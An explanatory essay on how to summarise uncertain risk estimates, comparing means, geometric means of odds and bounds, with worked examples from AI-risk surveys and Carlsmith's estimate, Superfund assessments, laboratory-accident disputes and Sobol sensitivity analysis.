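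The geometric mean of odds gives more weight than the ordinary mean to answers close to 0% or 100%. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the ordinary mean is 83% and the geometric mean of odds is 99%. Most of Froolow's respondents gave high probabilities for the individual steps, so using the geometric mean of odds raised the inputs and nearly doubled their product. But many of the simulated products were close to zero, so the same method lowered their average by a factor of six. The headline comparison of 18.7% with 1.6% combines these two effects. Adding parameter uncertainty barely changed the ordinary mean, which gives the chance that the catastrophe happens.

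The 1.6% figure also depended heavily on a few low answers. Froolow had to change every 0% to 1% before he could calculate it, because a single zero would have made the geometric mean zero. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the figure to about 7%.

Another problem was that mixing different people's answers loses the links between each person's own answers. A commenter on Froolow's essay imagined two forecasters, Aida, who gives each of six steps 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the mean of their totals is 47%. If a computer instead picks one of them at random for each step, most combinations include several of Aida's low answers, and the mean falls to 2.6%. Murray and colleagues avoid this by using the same expert's answers throughout each draw.

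Froolow accepted that this was the strongest objection. He found only modest correlations between the answers to different questions, and tested their effect by multiplying each respondent's own six answers together. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the ordinary mean from about 9.6% to about 17.3%. He did not think an error of this size would matter much when people's estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. But it matters a good deal for the Future Fund's question, because an ordinary mean of 17.3% is slightly above the fund's own 15%, and so gives no reason to think that the fund had overestimated the risk.

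### The fair betting figure

The commenter who reported the 9.65% figure worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in judging the contest. He pointed out that the Future Fund had defined its probabilities as fair betting odds and argued that the geometric mean gives the wrong answer for bets.

In his example, someone tosses two coins, and you win only if both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think the two possibilities are equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the two summaries are:

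mean = (1% + 49%) / 2 = 25%  
geometric mean of odds = √(1/99 × 49/51) = 0.0985, or a probability of 9%

Suppose a bet pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. With a 25% chance of winning, you would expect to gain $5. With a 9% chance, you would expect to lose about $11, so you would turn the bet down. If you played many times, with a newly chosen second coin each time, you would win about a quarter of the games and make money. Reporting 25% would also give you the best average score under the usual rules for scoring forecasts, which reward honest credences.

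In reply, Froolow said that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and that the contest rules did not require entrants to share the fund's idea of probability. His main point was that people should look at the whole distribution before deciding what to do. Suppose one particular electrician may have wired a house. If he did, the risk of fire is 50% a year, and otherwise it is 1%. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk is 10%, but the owner should find out who did the wiring rather than plan for 10%. Froolow likewise wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether AI risk is high or low, and to prepare a separate plan for each case.

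This is a good argument for research, but not for the 1.6% figure. The objector also pointed out that one can split almost any probability into high and low cases in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. The split is useful only if it is based on something people could discover, like the electrician's name, or something they cannot change. Froolow's split is based on disagreements between survey respondents, which further research might not resolve.

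### Pooling forecasts from different people

The strongest argument for the geometric mean of odds applies to a different task, combining several people's forecasts into one. Jaime Sevilla, an AI researcher, recommended it in 2021 as the default way to do this.

One of his arguments is that the ordinary mean does not reflect how confident the most confident forecaster is. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with special knowledge gives it one in 1,000. The mean is about 5%. If the insider says one in 10,000 instead, the mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

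He also appeals to external Bayesianity. If forecasters agree on the strength of new evidence, it should not matter whether they pool their forecasts before or after updating on it. Suppose one forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 1 and another with odds of 1 to 100, and both agree that a new report multiplies the odds by 10. If they pool first, the geometric mean of their odds is 1 to 10, and the report raises it to 1 to 1. If they update first, they have odds of 10 to 1 and 1 to 10, and the geometric mean is again 1 to 1. With the ordinary mean of probabilities, pooling first gives 77% and updating first gives 50%. A defender of the ordinary mean can reply that the report should also change how much we trust each forecaster. If we reweight the forecasters accordingly, both orders give 77%.

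Sevilla's third argument for the geometric mean of odds is its track record. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods using 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about world politics, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the ordinary mean and the median. A commenter then tested it on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the ordinary mean 0.122. The advantage is small and was measured only on questions that have resolved. It may not carry over to events that forecasters consider very unlikely.

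Writers disagree even about how to pool estimates from different experts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and does not know which to trust. The post argues for averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5%, instead of taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3.2%.

Toby Ord, a co-author of the paper on the Fermi paradox whose method Froolow used, thought the right average depends on what it will be used for. Suppose a safe option is worth 10 and a risky one is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. One expert puts the chance of success at 10% and another at 0.1%. The mean, 5.05%, makes the risky option worth about 25, which is better than the safe option, while the geometric mean of odds makes it worth about 5, which is worse. Ord would use the mean here. But suppose the same two figures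 are estimates of an institution's annual chance of collapse. They imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years, whereas averaging the risks first gives 5.05% a year and an expected lifetime of only about 20 years. Ord's solution is to calculate the quantity of interest for each expert and then average the results.

He also gave an example in which every kind of averaging fails. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say so while holding the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. This can be worked out only from both answers together, but any average of them is 50%.

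In later guidance, Sevilla kept the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling people's considered opinions, but recommended the ordinary mean for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. The coin bet is such a case, because the second coin cannot favour both heads and tails. The FTX commenter proposed a similar compromise for Froolow's problem, in which one could pool the experts' estimates of each input geometrically, put a distribution around each pooled estimate and simulate the product, but should then use the ordinary mean of the simulated products to decide what to do. Another defender of geometric pooling thought that Froolow should have pooled each respondent's total, which gives the 2.3% mentioned above, instead of mixing their answers.

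### Means and medians in surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys of AI researchers usually report both a mean and a median, and readers can get very different impressions depending on which one a journalist quotes. The research group AI Impacts has run such surveys since 2016. In one question, it asks respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

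*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the 2023 survey. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results for the next survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |

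The median researcher's estimate of the risk doubled in about a year, while the mean estimate rose by only about an eighth. The median can jump because people tend to answer in round numbers. In the later survey, three versions of the question drew 1,489 answers in total, with a mean of 18.2%, and Portfolio reports that 51% of them were 10% or higher. If a few per cent of the respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10% and the mean would barely have moved.

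The mean is well above the median because a minority of researchers gave high figures. About 26% of the pooled answers were 25% or higher. These answers would account for nearly two-fifths of the mean even if everyone else had answered at the top of their bracket, so their actual share must be higher. The mean and median can be close when answers are less skewed. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the self-selected audience gave a mean answer of 50.5%, and the median was in the 40–60% band.

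The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is the chance one would assign after deciding to trust a single respondent picked at random. That is a strange way to form an opinion, but it takes the worried minority into account. Neither average can correct for who answered. Portfolio reports a response rate of about 10%, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey drew on. Some insiders give high figures. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half. But the interviewers found participants through their own contacts, so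 these figures are not typical either.

### When the tail decides the mean

A probability cannot exceed 1, so its mean is always finite. Losses have no such limit, and the mean loss can depend almost entirely on disasters larger than any on record. Suppose the chance that a disaster costs more than x million pounds is 1/x^α, for x ≥ 1. The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare.

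| α | Median loss | Share above £100 million | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | £1.8 million | 0.4% | £6 million |
| 1.1 | £1.9 million | 0.6% | £11 million |
| 1.0 | £2 million | 1% | Infinite |

An analyst with records of 100 disasters would expect at most about one loss above £100 million in all three cases. The analyst could hardly use these records to tell which row was correct, even though the mean loss ranges from £6 million to infinity.

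In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the cost of climate change has this problem. Economists commonly assume that an extra pound matters more to people the poorer they are. If c is consumption as a share of today's level, the value of an extra pound is proportional to c^(−η), where η measures how strongly people dislike being poor. If we write c as e^(−y), a larger y means a worse disaster, and the value of an extra pound is proportional to e^(ηy), which grows exponentially with y.

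If analysts knew that y followed a normal distribution with a known spread, very bad outcomes would become rare faster than their harm grew, and the mean would be finite. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, so the normal distribution is replaced by Student's t-distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of y. The harm grows exponentially, which eventually outpaces this decline and makes the mean infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the mean remains infinite with any finite amount of data. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that people should give up almost everything they have today to protect themselves against the worst outcomes. Weitzman did not recommend this, and set a minimum level of consumption related to the value people place on survival. This made the mean finite, but it depended heavily on where he set the minimum.

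William Nordhaus of Yale replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people would pay without limit to avoid even a minute chance of losing everything. He thought the second condition unrealistic, since it would also require unlimited spending against a tiny risk from an asteroid. Using his own model of the economy and the climate, he found that a catastrophe occurred only if the climate was very sensitive to carbon dioxide, damage rose steeply with temperature, and governments failed to respond. People can learn about the first two as the climate warms and change policy accordingly.

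Weitzman accepted that nobody should take the infinity literally, but maintained that the result still depends on judgements about the tail that data cannot settle. In the bottom row of the table, the mean is £7.9 million if the loss is capped at £1 billion and £14.8 million if it is capped at £1 trillion, while the median is £2 million in both cases.

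## Conservative and pessimistic bounds built from extreme inputs

When analysts cannot settle how heavy a tail is, they sometimes report a bound instead of an average. A bound is a figure that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. Analysts usually calculate it by picking a cautious value for every input and multiplying the values together, which makes the product more cautious than any of the inputs. In the 1980s and 1990s, American regulators and their critics argued about how much more cautious it was and whether the extra caution did any harm.

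### Six levels of treatment

In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) distinguished six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The table follows Abrahamsson's (2002) account of them in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*.

| Level | What the analyst produces | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Identifying hazards | A list of the ways things can go wrong | Supports a decision only where precautions are cheap or the policy allows no risk at all |
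| 1. Worst case | The largest possible loss, without a probability | Somebody can always imagine a worse one |
| 2. Plausible upper bound | The worst that one can reasonably expect | The amount of caution varies from case to case |
| 3. Best estimate | One central figure, usually from central inputs | Gives no idea of the uncertainty |
| 4. Single distribution | The full spread of possible results | Mixes chance with lack of knowledge |
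| 5. Family of distributions | A separate account of chance and of lack of knowledge | Can be complex and costly |

The 1957 report WASH-740 was a level 1 analysis because it described the consequences of a terrible reactor accident without giving its likelihood. Carlsmith's 5% is a best estimate. Baker and Tatom's two-loop simulation of explosives accidents was a level 5 analysis.

The literal worst case is uninformative in a multiplicative risk model because every step might be certain, which would make the probability of any catastrophe 100%. Analysts therefore use a plausible upper bound, which Abrahamsson calls by far the most common approach in many branches of engineering. Fire engineers, for example, design public buildings to cope with a severe but believable fire, but "believable" has no fixed meaning. One engineer may plan for a fire worse than 90% of fires and another for one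 worse than 99.9%, and the designs would not show which threshold each had used.

Paté-Cornell did not want the highest level of analysis for everything, because people often make sound decisions without numbers. But she argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) that an average alone is not enough for someone who worries most about extreme losses. She also thinks that anyone who leaves a rare but grave scenario out of an analysis should say so.

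### Every input high, or every input low

The six-factor example shows what happens when an analyst tries to get a plausible upper bound by choosing a plausible upper bound for each input. Each factor has a median of 0.316 and an error factor of 3, so its 5th percentile is 0.105 and its 95th is 0.949. Setting all six low, and then all six high, gives:

0.1054⁶ = 1.37 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 729,000  
0.9487⁶ = 0.73, or 73%

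Assuming independent inputs, the 90% interval for the product ran only from 1 in 14,700 to 1 in 68. The all-high figure of 73% is 49 times the top of that interval, so calling it a "95% upper bound" would be badly wrong, even though each input was set at its own 95% upper bound.

To find the percentile that it really represents, we can work with logarithms again. Each input is 1.645σ above its centre, so the product is 6 × 1.645σ above its own centre. But the standard deviation of the product is only √6 × σ if the inputs are independent. The distance in standard deviations is therefore:

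z = (6 × 1.645σ) / (√6 × σ) = 1.645 × √6 = 4.03

This bound is at about the 99.997th percentile because all six inputs would rarely be so unfavourable at once. If the input distributions are right, the true risk has roughly a 1 in 36,000 chance of being higher.

The calculation changes if the inputs are correlated. Suppose one unknown, such as how competent people are, determines whether all six factors are high or low. Then whenever one factor is at its 95th percentile, so are the others, and their product is at its 95th percentile too. If each pair of logarithms has a correlation of 0.5, multiplying the six 95th-percentile values gives a figure at about the 98.4th percentile of the product. Whether 73% is far too high or an ordinary upper bound therefore depends on how strongly the inputs are correlated, which the multiplication alone does not show.

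The effect is known as compounded conservatism, or "creeping safety". Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes it in general terms: if each of several independent inputs is at a high percentile p, their product is at a higher percentile p′. The gap depends on p, the number of inputs and their relative uncertainties. For lognormal inputs, if z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to p, the number for the product is:

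z′ = z × (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Little compounding occurs when one input is much more uncertain than the rest. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of three equally uncertain inputs gives the 99.8th percentile of the product. If one input has a σ five times as large as each of the others, the same calculation gives the 98.7th percentile.

Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two measures of the effect. The first is the percentile at which the multiplied figure falls. The second is the ratio of that figure to the one the analyst presumably wanted, such as the true 95th percentile. The table gives both for independent inputs with an error factor of 3.

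| Number of inputs, each at its 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Ratio to the product's true 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 |
| 2 | 99.0th | 1.9 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 4.0 |
| 6 | 99.997th | 49 |

Cullen also examined five published simulations. Conservatism compounded greatly in some and less in others, as expected from the formula. The ratio is often her more useful measure, because a move from the 99.8th to the 99.997th percentile sounds trivial but can multiply the cost of meeting a standard.

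### Toxic waste sites

Estimates of environmental risk multiply many uncertain quantities. The formula in Resources' *How Certain Is That Environmental Risk Estimate?* has six elements, including the amount of the substance, how far it disperses, how many people it reaches and how they respond to a dose. These calculations mattered for Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up abandoned toxic waste.

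The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set two goals for Superfund clean-ups. The added cancer risk after a clean-up should be between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above the chosen target. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, accepted those goals as the agency's decision to make. They complained that the agency then instructed analysts, in its own guidance, to combine so many cautious assumptions that clean-ups had to be far stricter than the goals required.

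Suppose a person's risk depends on how much well water they drink, how many years they live near the site and how much of the chemical reaches their tap. If the three vary independently and by similar amounts, a person at the 90th percentile for each has a higher risk than 98.7% of the population. If the clean-up target is set to protect that person, only 1.3% of people would exceed it, compared with the 5–10% the agency was willing to accept. Using the 95th percentiles reduces the share to about 0.2% and, with an error factor of 3 for each input, makes the clean-up four times stricter than protecting 95% of people would require.

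The distributions in this example describe real differences between people, whereas a distribution for a chemical's cancer potency describes scientists' uncertainty about it. An agency can decide to protect 95% of residents and check whether it has done so. A cautious potency estimate protects against a different error, in which the agency underestimates the chemical's potency and every resident's risk is higher than calculated.

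### The argument about caution

The policy analysts Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in their 1986 essay *The Dangers of Caution* that estimating risks with cautious bounds leads agencies to manage them badly. Some bounds are much more cautious than others, a problem they called asymmetric conservatism, so an agency that compares bounds may spend its money on the smaller danger.

For example, suppose a well-studied chemical causes an expected 10 deaths a year, and the only uncertain input to that estimate has an error factor of 2. The estimate's 95th percentile is 18 deaths. A second chemical causes an expected two deaths a year, but its estimate has three uncertain inputs, each with an error factor of 3. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of those inputs gives 28 deaths. An agency that ranked the chemicals by these bounds would deal with the second before the first, although removing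 the first would be expected to save five times as many lives. The agency might also encourage manufacturers to replace the second chemical with the first.

Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, replied at length to critics of caution but accepted this point. His example was a rule that assumes the most exposed person lives on the boundary of a waste site, directly in the path of the pollution. This assumption is nearly true at some sites, but at others the nearest house is hundreds of yards away. He also accepted that caution can discourage research. If an agency always uses the animal test that shows the greatest danger, a company that pays for another test can only make its position worse.

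Finkel disagreed with some critics about how cautious the estimates were. They had argued that if each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that the product is too low is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. That is the chance that all five are too low, but the product can also be too low when one input is a severe underestimate and the other four are slightly too high. For three equally uncertain lognormal inputs, Finkel put the chance at about one in 500, which places the product at the 99.8th percentile. Multiplying the three 5% chances would give one in 8,000.

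He also pointed out that a bound can be extreme as a percentile and still be fairly close to the mean. His example has three inputs, each uncertain by a "factor of 100". He used that phrase for a range of about two standard deviations, so the error factor is about 44. If the median result is one death, the other figures are roughly:

| Summary of the result | Deaths |
|---|---|
| True 95th percentile | 700 |
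| Mean | 2,800 |
| Three 90th percentiles multiplied | 7,000 |
| Three 95th percentiles multiplied | 86,000 |

Here even the true 95th percentile is only a quarter of the mean. An official who rejected 7,000 as absurdly cautious and chose 700 would be using a figure well below the expected number of deaths. But 86,000 is 30 times the mean, so Finkel's example does not justify every cautious calculation.

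*The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, committee member Finkel's appendix to a National Academies report on air pollution, goes further and argues that if the inputs are so uncertain that the 95th percentile of each is below its mean, adding more inputs makes the multiplied bound less cautious relative to the mean. This is correct, but lognormal inputs meet that condition only if each has an error factor above 224. With the error factor of 3 in the six-factor example, the 95th percentile of each input is 2.4 times its mean, so the all-high figure of 73% is 2.4⁶, or about 190, times the mean of 0.38%. The critics are right about models with many moderately uncertain inputs, and Finkel is right about models whose inputs are uncertain enough to pass that threshold.

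Finkel also had several non-mathematical reasons to think that regulators' estimates were less cautious than they looked. The EPA assumed that risk is proportional to dose, which critics called the most cautious plausible assumption. They were wrong about vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer. At high doses, the enzymes that convert it into its dangerous form cannot keep up, so extra doses do less harm. A straight line drawn from high-dose animal tests therefore gave a potency nine times lower than one drawn from low-dose tests.

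The agency also assumed that all people are equally susceptible. Finkel thought it plausible that one person in 20 is at least about 25 times as susceptible as the typical person. If so, an estimate that was exactly right for the typical person would understate the average risk across the population by a factor of about seven. A cautious assumption elsewhere in the calculation might only offset this omission. But nobody could know whether it offset too little or too much, and Finkel admitted that reaching a sensible answer through a series of flawed steps is unsatisfying.

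His better argument for upper bounds was that a tumour in one mouse could greatly change the best estimate a regulator used. He compared two hypothetical animal tests that differed by a single tumour. The best estimates of the risk at a low dose were one in 1.7 million from one test and one in 10,000 from the other, a difference of more than 170 times. The upper bounds differed by only 25%.

Supporters of caution add that underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. An industry group had compared the EPA's estimates with an inflated forecast of how long a taxi would take to reach Dulles Airport. The National Academies appendix replied that most people do want a cautious forecast when they have a plane to catch, because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early. Finkel similarly interprets the choice of a 95th percentile as a judgement that an underestimate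 is 19 times as bad as an overestimate.

But there is another place to put that judgement. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes the approach of Talbot Page, who argued in 1978 that regulators should weigh the cost of missing a real danger against the cost of a false alarm. If p is the probability that a substance is dangerous, M the cost of missing a danger and F the cost of a false alarm, regulators should act when:

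p × M > (1 − p) × F

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator should act whenever the probability p that the danger is real is above 1%. This rule is very cautious, but all the caution comes from the weight given to missed dangers, and p is an ordinary credence. A regulator who uses an inflated probability counts the harm of a missed danger twice. Upper bounds are safer as a first filter for dangers too small to need further study, since a danger that looks small even with every input set high probably is small.

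Bounds also cause confusion when they are published alone. The EPA usually published an upper bound on a chemical's potency without the lower bound or the rest of the distribution. *Uncertainty and Variability*, from the National Academies, notes that readers could then mistake the upper bound for the full range of uncertainty, and that if a new study raised the bound, they might think the research had made scientists less certain.

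### Carlsmith's low-end and high-end inputs

Carlsmith used the same technique in both directions to test his main estimate of 5% for the risk from power-seeking AI. Multiplying low-end probabilities for all his premises gave about 0.1%, and multiplying high-end ones gave about 40%.

When all the inputs move in the same direction, the total changes by a much larger factor than any one of them. For example, if six equal factors multiply to 5%, each is about 61%. Lowering each to 32%, roughly half, cuts the total by a factor of 50, to 0.1%. Raising each to 86% increases the total to 40%.

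Carlsmith did not attach a percentile to "low-end" or "high-end", so the range has no exact meaning. Suppose the low and high values for each input mark a 90% interval. If the inputs all move together, 0.1% to 40% is also a 90% interval. If they are independent and similarly uncertain, that range covers about 99.99% of the distribution, and the 90% interval is only about 1% to 12%. Carlsmith observed that sampling the inputs from distributions narrows the range somewhat but misses some correlations between the inputs.

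The truth probably lies between these cases. Somebody who expects AI companies to behave recklessly would raise both the probability that they deploy dangerous systems and the probability that they fail to correct their mistakes. But views about when advanced AI will become possible have no obvious connection with views about whether losing control of it would be an existential catastrophe. A consistently pessimistic person could therefore believe the 40% figure, but it is a poor guide to the top of Carlsmith's own 90% interval.

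### A laboratory accident

In a dispute about laboratory accidents, opponents started from the same safety record and reached figures that differed by a factor of millions. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby called for a moratorium on research meant to create new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They estimated the expected number of deaths by multiplying three quantities:

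1. Workers in US high-containment laboratories had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
2. The chance that one infected worker would start widespread transmission was between 5% and 60%.
3. A pandemic would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people, according to the figures in their later erratum.

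The low and high results were:

0.2% × 5% × 20 million = 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year  
0.2% × 60% × 1.6 billion ≈ 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded the chance of a pandemic at the high end from 0.12% to 0.1%. Without rounding, the second result would be 1.9 million. Both results are averages over very many laboratory-years. Even at the high end, more than 99.8% of laboratory-years would have no pandemic.

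The low end of the range combines two low inputs and the high end combines two high ones, so the range is wider than either uncertainty alone would make it. If we treat the second and third quantities as independent and log-uniformly distributed across their ranges, the 90% interval is about 5,600 to 660,000 deaths, and the mean is about 160,000.

The range is too narrow in another respect, because both ends use the same infection rate, which is based on only four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. Another 2,044 equally dangerous laboratory-years might well produce two infections or seven. A standard 90% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 1.4 to 9.2, which means an infection rate between 0.07% and 0.45%. Including this sampling error at both ends would widen the published range to run from about 670 deaths to about 4.3 million. This would not change the argument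 much, since the death toll alone varies by a factor of 80.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center whose own research was at issue, published a very different calculation in 2015. None of the four infections had involved a virus, so he started from a rate of fewer than one viral infection in 2,044 laboratory-years. He then applied six further reductions for factors such as his own laboratory's precautions. He called several of them conservative, meaning that he believed the true reduction was larger, and said he had assumed the size of another. He concluded that an infection would escape from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

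Fouchier's starting point also leaves out sampling error. A record with no infections does not show that the expected number was below one. Kent had made the same point about strangelets on the Moon. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is three infections, or 0.15% per laboratory-year. This is close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used, so the absence of viral infections is weak evidence that viruses are safer to work with.

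Replacing one infection with three would cut Fouchier's result to 11 billion years, which would do little to answer his critics. His low estimate comes almost entirely from the six reductions, which together lower the risk from one in 2,044 to one in 33 billion. That is a factor of about 16 million, or an average of about 16 for each reduction. The infection record provides no evidence about factors of that size. Even 2,044 laboratory-years with all his precautions in place and no escapes would give an upper bound of only one in about 680 per year.

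Each reduction also has to be conditional on the failure of the earlier precautions. An infected worker who does not notice the symptoms may neither take antiviral drugs nor go into isolation. Multiplying the average effects of the two precautions would then underestimate the risk, even if each average was cautious. Fouchier's figure also excludes the chance that his argument is flawed.

In a published reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby defended their use of the general safety record and objected that Fouchier had too little evidence for his reductions. Both sides have a point. A laboratory with better precautions than average should have a lower risk than average, so the general record may overstate the danger in Rotterdam. But a moratorium would apply to other laboratories too, and a calculation based on one laboratory's practices cannot establish that the rest are safe.

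Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, also criticised the calculation in a letter to the journal that dealt with both the risk and the elapsed time. Expressing a small probability as a number of years can mislead. Thirty-three billion years is more than twice the age of the universe, which makes an accident sound impossible, but no laboratory will operate for even a tiny part of that time. The practical claim is that the chance of an escape is below one in 33 billion in each year that the work continues.

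That chance is more than three million times lower than the 0.01% at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a pandemic, even though a pandemic requires an escape first. Modest errors in Fouchier's reductions would close much of the gap. If each of the six were a third as large as he supposed, the result would fall by a factor of 3⁶, or 729, from 33 billion years to about 45 million.

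## Sensitivity analysis: which input moves the result

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for laboratory accidents ran from 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. To narrow that range, an analyst would first need to know which input made it so wide. Analysts often use sensitivity analysis to trace the uncertainty in a result back to its sources.

### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest method, the analyst sets every input to its central value, then lowers and raises one input and records the two results. The analyst resets that input before testing the next. A tornado diagram shows each input as a horizontal bar from its low result to its high one. The bars run from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart a funnel shape.

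The length of each bar depends on how far the analyst moves that input. The table shows the effect of moving each of Carlsmith's six premises by 10 percentage points, and then of setting each one to 100%. His overall estimate is 5.1%.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total with 10 points less | Total with 10 points more | Total if the premise is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build the systems | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
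| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at the limit of 100%) | 5.4% |

The third and fifth premises have the longest bars only because they have the lowest probabilities. Ten points is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%. If the analyst changes every input by the same proportion instead, all the bars have the same length, because in a product:

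(2X₁) × X₂ × … × Xₙ = 2 × (X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ)

Doubling any factor doubles the result, and halving any factor halves it, so the inputs differ in influence only by the width of their ranges. Ranking them by width shows which to study, but someone trying to reduce the risk should look for the factor that is cheapest to halve, which may be one whose value is already well known.

A probability near 100% has much more room to fall than to rise. Raising Carlsmith's sixth premise from 95% to 100% increases the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Lowering it to 50% reduces the total to 2.7%, and rejecting it reduces the total to zero. Carlsmith admitted that he had given this premise little thought, but an error in it could change the total substantially only if 95% is too high.

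### Shares of the variance

Suppose a risk has six independent factors with lognormal distributions. The first has a median of 1% and an error factor of 10. The other five each have a median of 30% and an error factor of 2. The median of the product is about 1 in 41,000. Moving the first factor across its 90% interval changes the result from 1 in 410,000 to 1 in 4,100, while moving any one of the others changes it only from 1 in 82,000 to 1 in 21,000.

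To find out how much of the total uncertainty each factor supplies, we can use the rule that the variances of independent logarithms add up. The variance of each logarithm is proportional to the square of the logarithm of its error factor:

first factor: (ln 10)² = 5.30  
other five: 5 × (ln 2)² = 2.40  
share of the first factor: 5.30 / 7.70 = 69%

error factor of the product: e^√7.70 ≈ 16  
error factor with the first factor known: e^√2.40 ≈ 4.7

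Learning the true value of the first input would narrow the result's error factor from about 16 to 4.7, while learning the other five would narrow it only to 10.

The general version of this calculation is the Sobol index, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a result Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is:

Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when Xᵢ has a particular value and all the other inputs vary. The numerator is the variance of that average as Xᵢ moves through its range. The same quantity has a more practical meaning because the total variance splits into two parts:

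V(Y) = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) + E[V(Y | Xᵢ)]

The second part is the variance that would remain, on average, if we learned the true value of Xᵢ. Learning the true value of the input with the highest index would therefore remove the most variance on average. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, Saltelli recommends using this index to set research priorities when every input would cost the same to measure.

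If we treat the death toll and the chance of widespread transmission in Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate as log-uniform, and include the sampling error in the infection rate, the death toll accounts for about 66% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. The chance of transmission accounts for 21% and the infection rate for 13%. Many more years of laboratory safety records would therefore narrow the range only slightly, although the laboratories' arguments were mostly about safety.

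The shares also depend on whether the analysis uses a logarithmic scale. Without logarithms, the first factor in the six-factor example has a Sobol index of only 38%, and the other five have 6% between them. The remaining 56% comes from interactions, since a high value of one factor adds more to the product when the others are high too. An input's total Sobol index also includes all the interactions it takes part in. It is 91% for the first factor and 17% for each of the others. These figures add up to more than 100% because each interaction is included in the total for every input involved. The ranking is the same in every version, but a statement that one input causes "69% of the uncertainty" means little unless the analyst gives the scale.

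### The corners of the input space

Andrea Saltelli has long objected to one-at-a-time tests. He and Paola Annoni give a geometric argument against them in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010).

The possible values of two inputs can be drawn as a square, and those of three inputs as a cube. Six inputs need a six-dimensional cube, which nobody can draw but which has a volume that we can calculate. A one-at-a-time test starts at the centre and moves straight towards the middle of each face. It never approaches a corner, where several inputs are extreme at once. All its points lie within the sphere that just touches the faces. If the cube has d dimensions and sides of length 1, and d is even, the volume of the sphere is:

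π^(d/2) / (2^d × (d/2)!)

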